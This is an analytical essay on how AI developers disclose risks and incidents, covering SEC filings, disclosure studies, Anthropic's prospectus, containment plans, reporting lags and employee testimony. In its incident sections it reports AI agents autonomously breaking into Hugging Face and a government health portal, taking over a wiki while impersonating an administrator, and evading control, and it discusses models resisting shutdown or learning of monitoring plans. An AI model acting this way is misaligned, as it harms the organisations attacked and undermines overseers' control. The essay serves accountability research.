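Companies listed on a US stock exchange have to describe their main risks to investors every year, and a false statement in these filings can cost them far more than a misleading safety page. The filings are unusually easy to compare because thousands of companies answer the same question in the same format. About half of the filings now mention AI. Hardly any mention catastrophic risk from AI, although Anthropic did when it applied to sell shares in 2026.

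### What companies must tell investors

The most useful filing for researchers is the 10-K, an annual report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. In its "Risk Factors" section, a company must describe the most significant risks to itself or its securities. Companies also file a 10-Q after most quarters and an 8-K when something important happens between these reports. A company files a prospectus on Form S-1 before it first sells shares to the public.

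False or incomplete filings can lead to lawsuits and criminal charges. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2025) reports that the SEC brought 583 enforcement actions in the 2024 fiscal year and obtained $8.2 billion in financial remedies. Some recent cases concerned "AI-washing", or exaggerated claims about AI. Companies therefore have legal reasons to mention the dangers of their AI and to avoid overstating what it can do.

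The duty to disclose covers only material information. Under the traditional test, as summarised in *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026), information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an event that may never happen, materiality depends on both its probability and its magnitude.

### AI risks in 10-K reports

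Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues collected more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies, covering 2020 to 2024. Their program extracted every sentence containing a term such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or "chatbot", which produced about 50,700 different sentences. They checked 385 random matches and found only two that weren't about AI, a precision of about 99.5%.

They didn't measure the program's recall. Its list of search terms includes "artificial general intelligence" but not "large language model" or "superintelligence". If a developer wrote that "our models" might escape human control, the program would miss the sentence unless it also contained a listed term.

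The share of companies mentioning AI among their risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. Most of the increase came after 2022, when the share was about 6%. In reports for 2024, 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but did not mention it in the section describing their business. Some of them may face real risks from other people's AI, while others may have added a standard paragraph.

The researchers read 444 risk sentences from 50 filings for 2024. The filings came from the ten largest listed US technology firms, 20 companies chosen at random, and 20 that had just begun to mention AI as a risk without describing it as part of their business. Two researchers independently labelled the risk in each sentence as legal, competitive, reputational or societal, and could choose more than one label. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.60 for competitive risks to 0.82 for societal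 ones.

They then sorted the societal risks into the 24 categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. They report no agreement figure for these finer categories, which matter most for catastrophic risk.

The ten technology firms were Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Netflix, Nvidia, Oracle and Tesla. On average, they wrote 17 sentences about legal risks from AI, 11 about competition and 8 about harm to society. Neither these firms nor the other 40 companies disclosed risks from dangerous capabilities, the category for AI that could cause mass harm through abilities such as deception, weapons development or copying itself. The published breakdown also has no entries for misalignment, meaning AI that acts against human goals.

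The category closest to catastrophic risk combines cyberattacks with weapons and mass harm. It was one of the most common, but a company could fall into it by warning about better-equipped hackers, as the energy technology firm Baker Hughes did. A high count is therefore poor evidence that companies are telling investors about catastrophic risks.

Meta told investors that there were "significant risks involved in developing and deploying AI". This statement gets a 1 on the 0–4 scale because it names no catastrophe. Meta also warned that it might not have "control over" how third parties use AI. A keyword search for loss of control could easily pick up that sentence, even though Meta was writing about other companies' practices.

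Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that large technology firms tend to blame societal risks on third parties and rarely acknowledge their own part. They give quotations but no count, so it is hard to tell how common this is.

At least five of the ten firms knew of such dangers, since their safety frameworks name biological or chemical weapons. Their lawyers may not have considered these dangers material, or may have seen more legal risk in describing them than in omitting them.

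### Looking beyond the annual report

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched more widely. They collected 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies: the top 100 by market value in December 2025 and a random 100 from the next 900. They included an annual report for every company and other documents such as sustainability reports, AI policies and safety frameworks, but excluded model cards.

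OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sorted 7,085 passages into the same 24 risk categories, and a human reviewer then decided whether each company had acknowledged each risk. One clear sentence recognising that a risk existed or was relevant counted as acknowledgement.

The researchers tested the model on 500 passages. Agreement on whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk, measured by kappa, was between 0.64 and 0.88 for the model and a person, but only between 0.43 and 0.72 for two people. The model did well by that standard, but the human scores also show that readers often disagree about what counts as acknowledging a risk.

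Of the top 100 companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. For the top 1,000, the estimate is 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%. The first figure needs no such interval because the researchers covered the whole group. For the second, each randomly chosen company stands for nine. The published figures imply that about 65 of those 100 companies acknowledged nothing:

(32 + 9 × 65) / 1,000 = 61.7%

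Thirteen of the top 100 develop general-purpose AI. The table compares them with the larger groups.

| Risk | 13 developers | Top 100 | Top 1,000 (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 85% | 41% | 18.5% (12.4–24.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 62% | 35% | 16.1% (10.3–21.9) |
| Dangerous capabilities | 31% | 4% | 0.4% (0.4–3.1) |
| Misalignment | 15% | 2% | 0.2% (0.2–2.9) |
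| Unsafe racing between developers | 0% | 0% | 0.9% (0.0–4.9) |

The percentages for developers are based on only 13 companies, of which four acknowledged dangerous capabilities and two acknowledged misalignment. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are missing because they weren't listed on a stock exchange, while AMD, Apple and China Mobile are included. The 15% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often the leading developers acknowledge misalignment.

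The results are also nearly impossible to generalise to other large developers, because only two companies in the random sample were developers. For all developers in the top 1,000, the estimate for misalignment is 6.5%, with an interval of 6.5% to 93.5%.

The 15% also doesn't measure what developers tell investors. The two companies that acknowledged misalignment were Google and IBM, and neither of the passages quoted as evidence comes from an annual report. Google's is from the May 2024 version of its safety framework, which it had since replaced, and IBM's is from a paper on AI agents. The quoted examples of dangerous capabilities come from Google's and Amazon's safety frameworks. This is consistent with Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues finding no such disclosures in 10-Ks.

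Saeri and colleagues compared the acknowledgements with the judgements of 272 AI risk experts they had surveyed for a separate study. The experts rated how severe each risk was likely to be by 2030 and how responsible different kinds of company were for dealing with it. On average, they rated the responsibility of general-purpose AI developers at 4.9 out of 5 for both misalignment and dangerous capabilities, and at 4.6 for discrimination, which far more developers acknowledged.

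The experts' ranking of the risks by severity was only weakly related to the ranking by how many companies acknowledged them. The correlation was −0.16, where 1 would mean identical rankings and −1 opposite ones. Its confidence interval runs from −0.54 to 0.28, so a weak positive relationship is possible. The experts may also be wrong about severity, since many of these harms haven't happened yet.

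The researchers also looked for mitigations, meaning actions to reduce a risk. Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported at least one mitigation but only 68 acknowledged any risk, so at least three reported a mitigation without acknowledging a risk. Companies that did both seldom explained which mitigation addressed which risk.

The search may have missed some documents. The researchers successfully emailed 173 companies to ask for corrections, but only 16 replied.

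### Incidents that investors hear about

Chincholikar and Chawla tested whether companies tell investors about actual AI incidents, as distinct from warning them about what AI might do. They started with 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on media reports. They could match 307 to 21 US-listed companies, and searched each company's 8-K, 10-Q and 10-K filings from the 12 months after each incident.

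They put each incident in one of four classes, according to the most specific disclosure they found.

| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% (0.4–3.3) |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% (0.2–2.8) |
| Only a general warning about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% (86.7–93.6) |
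| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% (4.5–10.6) |

Chincholikar and Chawla counted the first two classes as disclosure, which gives 7 of 307, or 2.3% (0.9–4.6). Counting general warnings as well would have raised the total to 285, or 93%.

They had good reasons not to. A carmaker could print the same sentence about failures of driver assistance before and after a fatal crash, so an investor couldn't tell from it that anyone had died. Many of the warnings were also only loosely related to the incident, and just 84 of the 278 matched both the kind of technology and of harm. Under this rule, a company whose chatbot encouraged self-harm would get credit for a general warning if its filings mentioned only copyright disputes over generative AI.

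The coders agreed well overall, with a kappa of 0.73, but not on legal consequences, where the second coder disagreed with all three codes and kappa was about zero. The total is between five and seven, depending on how those cases are resolved, so the disagreement barely affects the main finding.

Chincholikar and Chawla also read every relevant filing for 40 incidents with no recorded disclosure and found no disclosures they had missed. Because the sample is small, they could still have missed disclosures for up to about 7% of such incidents, but even then roughly nine in ten incidents would remain undisclosed.

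Most of the seven disclosed incidents had cost the company money or led to legal proceedings. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. Alphabet and Microsoft were involved in 121 of the 307 incidents, and the researchers found none of those in either company's filings.

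Severity made no detectable difference to whether companies disclosed an incident. They disclosed 2 of the 42 severe incidents and 4 of the 215 limited ones, but with so few disclosures the study could have missed a real effect.

The result shows that reading a company's risk factors is a poor way to learn whether those risks have begun to materialise. The companies did not necessarily break the law. Many of the incidents may have been too small to matter to investors, and a company may have discussed some of them on its website or in a call with analysts.

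### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its S-1 in late October 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, 93 of its 335 pages (28%) are about risk. SpaceX, whose AI business makes the Grok models, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risk, or at most 15%. Page counts are a weak measure because long lists of risks are common in IPO filings, and Anthropic's list covers routine matters such as chip supply as well as catastrophe.

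The table codes some of Anthropic's warnings on the 0–4 scale. The codes apply only to the passages that news outlets quoted, and they are one reader's judgement.

| Subject | Anthropic's wording | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI in general | "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | 3 |
| Misuse | "to design biological weapons" | 2 |
| Autonomous AI | "harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" | 2 |
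| Fast progress | "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" | 1 |

The warning about autonomous AI gets a 2 because people might still be able to stop an AI that acts without human intervention. Anthropic also writes that models could "resist shutdown", but a model might do that in a test while people remain in control. A more lenient coder could combine the two statements and give them a 3. None of the quoted passages includes a probability of extinction or loss of control, so none gets a 4.

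Even the score of 3 is disputable. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* places the warning in a discussion of concerns about systems developed without enough safeguards. The Greek news site Newsbeast reports in *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο* that Anthropic attributes the warning to researchers and policymakers. If that is right, a coding scheme that credits a company only for its own views would record the 3 as reported speech and give Anthropic a 2 for its own assertions.

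The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, makes a similar complaint. He writes that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic is "downplaying the danger quite a lot" in order to sound like a normal company. The comparison with Anthropic's other statements partly supports him:

- Its safety page *Core views* also gets a 3, but there Anthropic gives the warning as its own and says what the company would have to do about it.
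- Its voluntary safety policy, which mentions existential threats, gets a 3 as well.
- In September 2026 Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI could lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet. None of the quoted risk factors has a date attached.
- Its 2025 submission to the White House got only a 2.

Anthropic was therefore more explicit with investors than with the White House, but less direct than on its own website. One would expect this if legal liability encourages a company to name a danger but not to explain how seriously it takes that danger.

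The quoted passages also differ from the safety page by describing losses to the company rather than to others. Anthropic warns that fast progress could lead to safety incidents, regulation or damage to its reputation, and so "adversely affect our business". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* similarly reports a warning that failing to manage safety risks could harm the company's brand and financial results. This is largely because the document is meant to inform investors about threats to their investment.

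Anthropic warns in its prospectus that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, could let a model pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate". In thezvi's reading, Anthropic also treats self-improvement as the core of its strategy and claims that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Investors can therefore see both the danger and the business case in one document, which is an advantage over a safety page that gives only the warning.

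Anthropic also named an actual incident, which most companies in Chincholikar and Chawla's study hadn't done. It described how a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its Claude Code tool in September 2025 to try to break into about 30 targets. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what can go wrong when AI acts autonomously. By the study's standards, the account of the hacking campaign would count as disclosure of the incident itself, although the researchers didn't search S-1s.

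Newsbeast, drawing on Politico, reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its public positions on AI safety and regulation could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts. It is uncertain how likely this is, but the warning gives other developers a commercial reason to be less candid.

### Materiality and harm to everyone

A catastrophic risk can be material to investors, and so appear in a filing, because a disaster would hurt the company's business. Anthropic told investors that a serious accident with any company's advanced AI could cause a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic too. A developer that expects customers, courts and governments to react to a disaster has reason to disclose the risk even if it doesn't care about humanity.

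Materiality, however, measures harm by what it costs investors. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing human extinction. Its shareholders' expected financial loss is 0.01 × $1 trillion, or $10 billion. A 1% chance of a bankruptcy that makes the shares worthless produces the same figure, because shareholders can't lose more than they invested and the calculation doesn't count the deaths of eight billion people.

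Securities filings can omit smaller catastrophes altogether. Property damage of just over $1 billion can count as a catastrophe under SB 53, but paying for all of it would cost a company worth $1 trillion only about 0.1% of its value. Investors might reasonably ignore that expense and worry only about lawsuits, new rules or lost customers. If nobody could trace the damage to the company's model, it might cost investors nothing.

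The SEC asks companies to describe risks to the company or its securities, and a lawyer drafting a filing will usually cover only those, even though reasonable investors care about more than one company's share price. Pension funds, for example, own shares in hundreds of companies, and their members have to live in the world those companies create. The threat of penalties is also a weaker deterrent when the risk is human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

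Some reforms would not fix this problem. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC specify which AI activities, risks and incidents are material. The proposal is modeled on the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule, which requires companies to report a material breach within four business days of deciding that it is material. The paper's examples of material AI incidents include systematic model failures, major outages and errors that affect many customers.

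Such a rule would probably have led companies to disclose more of Chincholikar and Chawla's 307 incidents. It would be less likely to prompt disclosure when a model worked as its user wanted and helped him make a weapon, unless the harm also affected the company.

Saeri and colleagues instead propose that all large companies report on a few common risks, and that each add the risks to which its industry is vulnerable and those it is responsible for addressing because of its role. A developer would then have to discuss misalignment because it builds the models, whether or not investors were worried. It could still publish a vague paragraph, so a regulator would also have to require evidence and an explanation of which safeguards address the risk.

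The simplest way to improve the coding of current filings is to record whether each sentence describes harm to the company, its customers or everyone. On the 0–4 scale, a warning about human extinction gets a 3 even if the only consequence the company describes is lower revenue. A separate column for who is harmed would distinguish that warning from one in which the company treats the deaths themselves as the loss.

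## What companies say in public and what happens inside them

The measures described so far compare public texts with one another or with a list of criteria, so they can't detect when a company knows of a danger but never discloses it publicly. Outsiders rarely see internal records, but they can check whether a company has published a plan for a danger it warns about, how long it took to report an accident, and whether its employees describe the risk the same way the company does.

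### Plans for a model that evades control

In 2026 Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practices in developing advanced AI, looked for published plans at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, it used only public material and checked four things:

- how well the company logs and monitors what its systems do internally
- whether it stops a system after finding repeated violations
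- whether it brings in independent auditors
- above all, whether it has a specific containment plan

Guidelight defines a containment plan as a protocol, written in advance, that takes effect when a company detects a model trying to evade human control. The plan should state which access rights the company will revoke, who may keep working with the model and on what terms, and when the company must shut the model down completely.

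| Company | Result for containment | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Highest, 3 out of 5 | Has a procedure for restricting access, suspending work and shutting a model down, and has used it |
| Google | In between | The assessment doesn't reflect all its safety measures; no answer on whether an unpublished plan exists |
| xAI | In between | None reported |
| Meta | Among the two lowest | Declined to say whether it has an internal plan; pointed to its system for assessing AI risks |
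| Anthropic | Among the two lowest | Would assess the risk to decide whether containment was appropriate |

OpenAI scored a 3 because it had repeatedly suspended work, including training and the internal use of models, after safety incidents, though it hadn't published a formal plan for responding to future ones. A strict measure of disclosure would give no credit for these pauses and would record them separately, as conduct. Since even OpenAI, the highest scorer, had published no formal plan, probably none of the five companies had published a complete one.

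Anthropic's low result is surprising because it warns about loss of control more than most developers do, and it came first in both the Future of Life Institute's index and SaferAI's scoring of safety frameworks. Evidently, a company can describe a danger at length without publishing how it would respond to an incident. Guidelight pointed to Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, which doesn't mention restricting a model's deployment as a possible response to a misalignment incident.

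Anthropic's reply is partly defensible. Models under test often try small workarounds, and shutting a system down each time would be excessive. But a containment plan exists so that staff don't have to work out the rules during an emergency, when stopping a valuable model may cost a lot of money. Anthropic could keep room for judgement by publishing the questions its risk assessment would ask and naming who makes the decision.

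The replies also show that outsiders can conclude little from the absence of a published plan. OpenAI says it has a procedure it hasn't published, and its past pauses make that believable. Google and Meta wouldn't say whether they have one. That is harder to excuse than keeping the contents private, because confirming that a procedure exists wouldn't help an attacker or a competitor.

Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist, said he was surprised at how little the companies disclose about how they would respond to a serious loss of control. He used to work on safety at OpenAI, which ranked first. Readers could better judge whether his past job affected the scores if a second person had scored the same documents without knowing his results.

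Lawmakers are starting to ask for some of this information. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require them to build and maintain a technical means of shutting a model down in an emergency. A containment plan also needs someone who knows when to use it.

### Two kinds of disclosure lag

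An incident gives researchers something firmer than a plan, because it has a date. They can measure how long the developer took to report it in two ways: from the event itself, or from the day the company found out. The two are related:

lag from event = time to discovery + lag from discovery

How long a company takes to discover a problem depends mainly on how well it monitors its own systems. The delay between discovery and public disclosure is closer to a measure of candour, because the company already knows about the problem and can choose when to disclose it.

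The table covers four cases from 2026. The lag is a range where only the month of an event or discovery is public. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and Hugging Face hosts AI models for other developers.

| Incident | Event | Company learned | Who disclosed first | Company's first report | Lag from event | Lag from discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent on the Medicare portal | 18 June | August | OpenAI, to the Australian government | 10 September | 84 days | 10–40 days |
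| OpenAI agents' intrusion at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, on 16 July | Within days of Hugging Face's announcement | At least 7 days | Probably a few days |
| Anthropic models' breaches of three organisations | From April | Unknown | Anthropic | 30 July | 91–120 days for the earliest | Unknown |
| Google incident | May | Unknown | The press | September | 93–152 days | Unknown |

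The distinction matters in the Medicare case, where OpenAI told the Australian government about the incident 84 days after it happened. If OpenAI learned of the incident on 1 August, it took 44 days to find out and another 40 to tell the government, which suggests it was slow to report. If it learned on 31 August, it took 74 days to find out and only 10 to report, which suggests it didn't know what its agent had been doing.

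AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #78* recounts that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack against it, and that OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried it out. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, four days after the public learned of the attack. This looks like a failure of monitoring, and these dates give no sign that OpenAI withheld the news.

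Anthropic disclosed its breaches itself, two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement. The long lag between the breaches and their disclosure may partly be to its credit. If the announcement led Anthropic to search its old records, it found incidents that a less careful company would have missed, and each old incident made its lag look worse. Google's case is less favourable because it confirmed its incident only after journalists had reported it.

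A fifth case is harder to date. Moody (2026), in the technology blog Techdirt, describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. By 26 May they were posting under a name made to look like an administrator's, but the news didn't come out until early September, about 14 or 15 weeks later. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known for many months. If that is right, the lag from discovery could be longer than in the Medicare case. A careful coder would leave the cell blank until an admission or a dated internal message supported an entry.

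### What a lag can't measure

Averages of these figures would be misleading because an incident has no lag until somebody discloses it. Suppose a company has five incidents on the same day. It reports three of them after 30 days and still hasn't reported the other two after 150. The average lag for the known incidents is 30 days. Counting the unreported ones at 150 days each raises the average to 78, and even that is too low because they are still unreported. In practice, nobody outside the company knows that the other two exist, so a company that hides its worst incidents can appear to have the shortest average lag.

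Who receives the report also matters. A developer could warn a victim within hours, tell a regulator a week later and inform the public after three months. These are all disclosures, so a table should date each one separately. In the Medicare case the victim was also a government, so 10 September is when the affected party learned of the incident, or at least when OpenAI told it.

For comparison, agents took unsanctioned actions during cyber tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) says the institute "promptly" brought in Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the institute's American counterpart, the software platform GitHub and the models' developers. The case can't go in the table because "promptly" isn't a date. The institute also had less to lose than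 a developer does, because it doesn't sell the models. Still, the case shows that an organisation can share an incident with those affected before it publishes a full account.

Legal deadlines are an obvious remedy. SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. If California's 15-day limit had applied to the Medicare incident, OpenAI's 10 September report would have been on time only if the company had learned of the incident on or after 26 August.

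The limit may well not have applied. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that enters a government website without hurting anyone could fall outside both definitions.

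The European Union has a similar gap. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act's definition of a "serious incident" was written for AI systems and never adapted to their underlying models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Institute thinks only the last could plausibly apply to the Hugging Face attack, and a lawyer could dispute whether a break-in at a software company seriously harmed its property.

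Deadlines that run from discovery also do little to encourage monitoring, since a company that never looks for incidents can't report one late. SB 53 exempts both incident reports and assessments of internal use from public records requests, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents each year. Companies' disclosures to investors are unlikely to supply the missing details, because Chincholikar and Chawla found few incidents in securities filings.

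A common standard would at least make companies' disclosures comparable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three of the summer's incidents at Level 2 on its own scale for loss of control and listed disclosure standards among the open questions. If developers had to report every incident at or above a fixed level, a researcher could treat a missing report as a breach, whereas at present it may only reflect a different idea of what is worth reporting.

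### What employees can and can't show

Employees see test results, incident reports and arguments that never reach the public. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone, by the end of the decade according to a Hindustan Times headline. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on testing whether its alignment methods fail, has put the odds of AI killing off humanity above 10%, according to Hindustan Times' *Companies need to prove their safety measures work*.

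On the 0–4 scale used earlier, Hubinger's estimate scores 4 because it gives a probability of extinction. Anthropic's own pages and prospectus score at most 3, so the company is less specific than one of its senior safety researchers. His estimate doesn't contradict anything Anthropic has published. It is also compatible with Amodei's 25% estimate for AI going catastrophically wrong, since that figure could include disasters that people survive.

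NDTV reported that Coxon left before his equity in the company vested, so he apparently gave up money to speak out. That makes it hard to dismiss his warning as promotion for Anthropic. He could still be mistaken, since his resignation shows only that he believed the danger was great.

Facts that staff have witnessed are more useful for checking a company than staff forecasts, because other people can confirm them. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, reports a claim that can be checked in this way from Alan Chan and Sam Manning, research fellows who have co-written work with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They say that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". If so, the safeguards that a developer describes for its public product may be missing from the version its own staff use, which may be more powerful. Chan and Manning are outsiders and "many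 times" is vague, but someone with access could settle it by listing every internal model and the safeguards running on it.

Anonymous accounts are harder to use. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* summarises an Axios story, based on more than two dozen sources, in which employees of OpenAI and Anthropic worried that executives would put profit ahead of safety. Some thought their companies should stop development immediately. Researchers were still looking for ways to contain unreleased models, and staff disagreed about whether to release them at all.

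The story is good evidence that these arguments were taking place, but not of how many people were on each side, because two dozen sources are a small part of either workforce and reporters look for people with something alarming to say. One complaint was that executives had become "out of touch" with the severity of the risks. This would be an odd complaint about Anthropic, whose chief executive had just warned that AI agents might take over the internet within a year. Tom's Hardware doesn't attribute the complaint to either company, so it may apply mainly to OpenAI. Alternatively, the staff may have meant that their leaders' decisions didn't match their warnings.

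### The employees' letter

In 2026, employees of AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that calls for control over the pace of AI development. A letter with many signatures includes more voices than a few individual accounts, but the signatories chose themselves, so we can't tell from the number of signatures how many of their colleagues agree.

The number of employees who sign a letter is a poor guide to how many agree with it. Suppose 100 people sign at a company with 2,000 employees. If half of those who agree with the letter are willing to sign it, 200 people agree, or 10% of the staff. If only one in ten is willing, 1,000 people agree, or 50%. Comparing signature counts between companies is no more reliable, because staff at one may fear for their jobs while staff at another know that the chief executive approves.

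According to a reporter's notes from Sam Altman's visit to Congress, reproduced in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, Altman called the employees' petition "very important" and said OpenAI took part in its "language". The notes don't show how much the company contributed. If it helped with the wording, the petition is weaker evidence of a dispute between staff and management, and OpenAI employees probably risked less by signing it. Employees with stronger views may have accepted a milder text to get the company's support.

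The chief executives were saying similar things. On 12 September, within days of Coxon's resignation, NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that Amodei and Altman both wanted the industry to slow down, and that OpenAI would delay its first sale of shares. If OpenAI delayed the sale for safety, the delay is stronger evidence than the statement, because postponing a sale can be expensive. But companies also postpone sales for ordinary financial reasons.

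When staff and executives use the same language about risk, testimony about their beliefs is no longer a useful test. The test is then whether the company acts on what it says. The Future of Life Institute judged that OpenAI's actions fall short of its rhetoric, and Anthropic's critics point to its weakened pledge to pause.

Self-selection also affects who works at a company. People who fear extinction may be more likely to join a company that talks about it, especially in a job like Hubinger's. People who lose faith in their employer tend to leave, and those who stay often own shares that would lose value if development stopped. These effects can bias staff views in different directions, so nobody can correct for them by assuming that staff are more worried than they seem, or less.

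An anonymous survey of all technical staff, run by an outside organisation, would be much better. It should show employees sentences the company has published, ask whether each matches what they know, and report the response rate. A question such as "Did the last system card leave out a result that you considered important?" would test disclosure directly, whereas "Do you think AI is dangerous?" would measure employees' opinions.

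### Whether employees are free to speak

Silence from staff is weak evidence that they have no concerns if their contracts forbid criticism. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to disparage the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreements also barred them from mentioning that the terms existed. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the terms. Two months later Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged on LessWrong that some of his company's severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms, and said Anthropic wouldn't enforce them.

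A count of public critics before mid-2024 would therefore have understated the number of critics at both companies. Equity can also discourage criticism without any contract clause, because an employee whose shares vest next year has a good reason to wait before speaking out. Researchers who compare companies by how many former staff speak out should first record what each company made them sign.

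In June 2024 a group of current and former employees, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to enforce non-disparagement terms against people who raise concerns about risk, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, and much of what worried them was legal.

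SB 53 partly addresses that argument. It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

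SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who came across a worrying result might not qualify. It covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not interviews. An employee who went to the press, as Axios's sources did, would have to rely on other laws. SB 53 may therefore lead staff to tell the state more about internal practice while the public record stays the same.

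### Reasons to keep information back

Developers have security reasons for withholding some of what researchers want to see. A detailed containment plan would show an attacker which alarms to avoid. A model might also find the plan in its training data or on the web, which would be a problem if the plan depended on keeping the monitoring methods secret from the model. These reasons apply to technical details, not to whether a plan exists, who can order a shutdown, or when an incident took place.

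Legal liability is a broader deterrent to making specific public commitments. California can already fine a company for not following its own framework. According to Inc. Russia, lawyer Lily Li, founder of Metaverse Law, says a company could also face claims of misleading advertising if it fails to meet a very specific public commitment. The law could reduce this deterrent by protecting companies that publish a specific plan, follow it in good faith and report where they fell short.

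Competition is the weakest of the usual reasons for withholding information about an incident that harmed outsiders. An incident report may reveal what an unreleased model can do, which competitors would like to know. But the organisation whose systems the model entered needs enough information to repair them, and the company can provide that without describing the model's full abilities. Competition is a better reason for withholding details of training methods, which few people need in order to judge the danger.

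Most of these objections apply to publication, and much less to showing the material to an outsider who has agreed to keep it confidential. OpenAI gave outside investigators some access after the Hugging Face attack, and METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. That figure is much more informative than a company's statement that "some agents" misbehaved. But the Hindustan Times notes that the investigators struggled to get the full dataset and couldn't query the model involved.

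According to the notes that thezvi reproduces, Altman told reporters that the rogue model had been permanently deactivated. Outsiders cannot confirm this. Deactivation is a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it could prevent investigators from testing it later. A company could meet both needs by keeping a copy offline and letting an approved outsider run it under strict controls.

### The embedded evaluators

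In September 2026 Amodei proposed more permanent access, with outside evaluators working inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and that Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same.

So far a coder can record these promises only as made. To record them as kept, the coder would need to know who the evaluators are, when they started and what they may see. The White House accord could make this harder to code, because its signatories also agreed to have an external auditor or evaluator by 31 December 2026. A company might hire one firm and claim to have met both commitments, although an annual audit is very different from a permanent presence.

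A permanent evaluator could answer several questions that outsiders can't. Someone with access to OpenAI's incident log in August could have noted the day the company learned about the Medicare portal. The same person could check whether safeguards were running on internal models, or confirm that a containment plan existed by reading it, even if it was too sensitive to publish.

Critics doubt that a private arrangement will be independent enough. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has argued that relying on private auditors such as METR risks conflicts of interest. An evaluator who embarrasses a company may not be invited back, and people who share an office with developers for a year may come to share their views. The Hindustan Times argues for continuous access that the company can't withdraw, funded by the government if necessary, and compares this access to the scrutiny banks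 receive.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports, citing CNN, that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Altman has said that independent federal auditing "makes a lot of sense" and that he is open to mandatory testing before release, though the "right version matters a lot".

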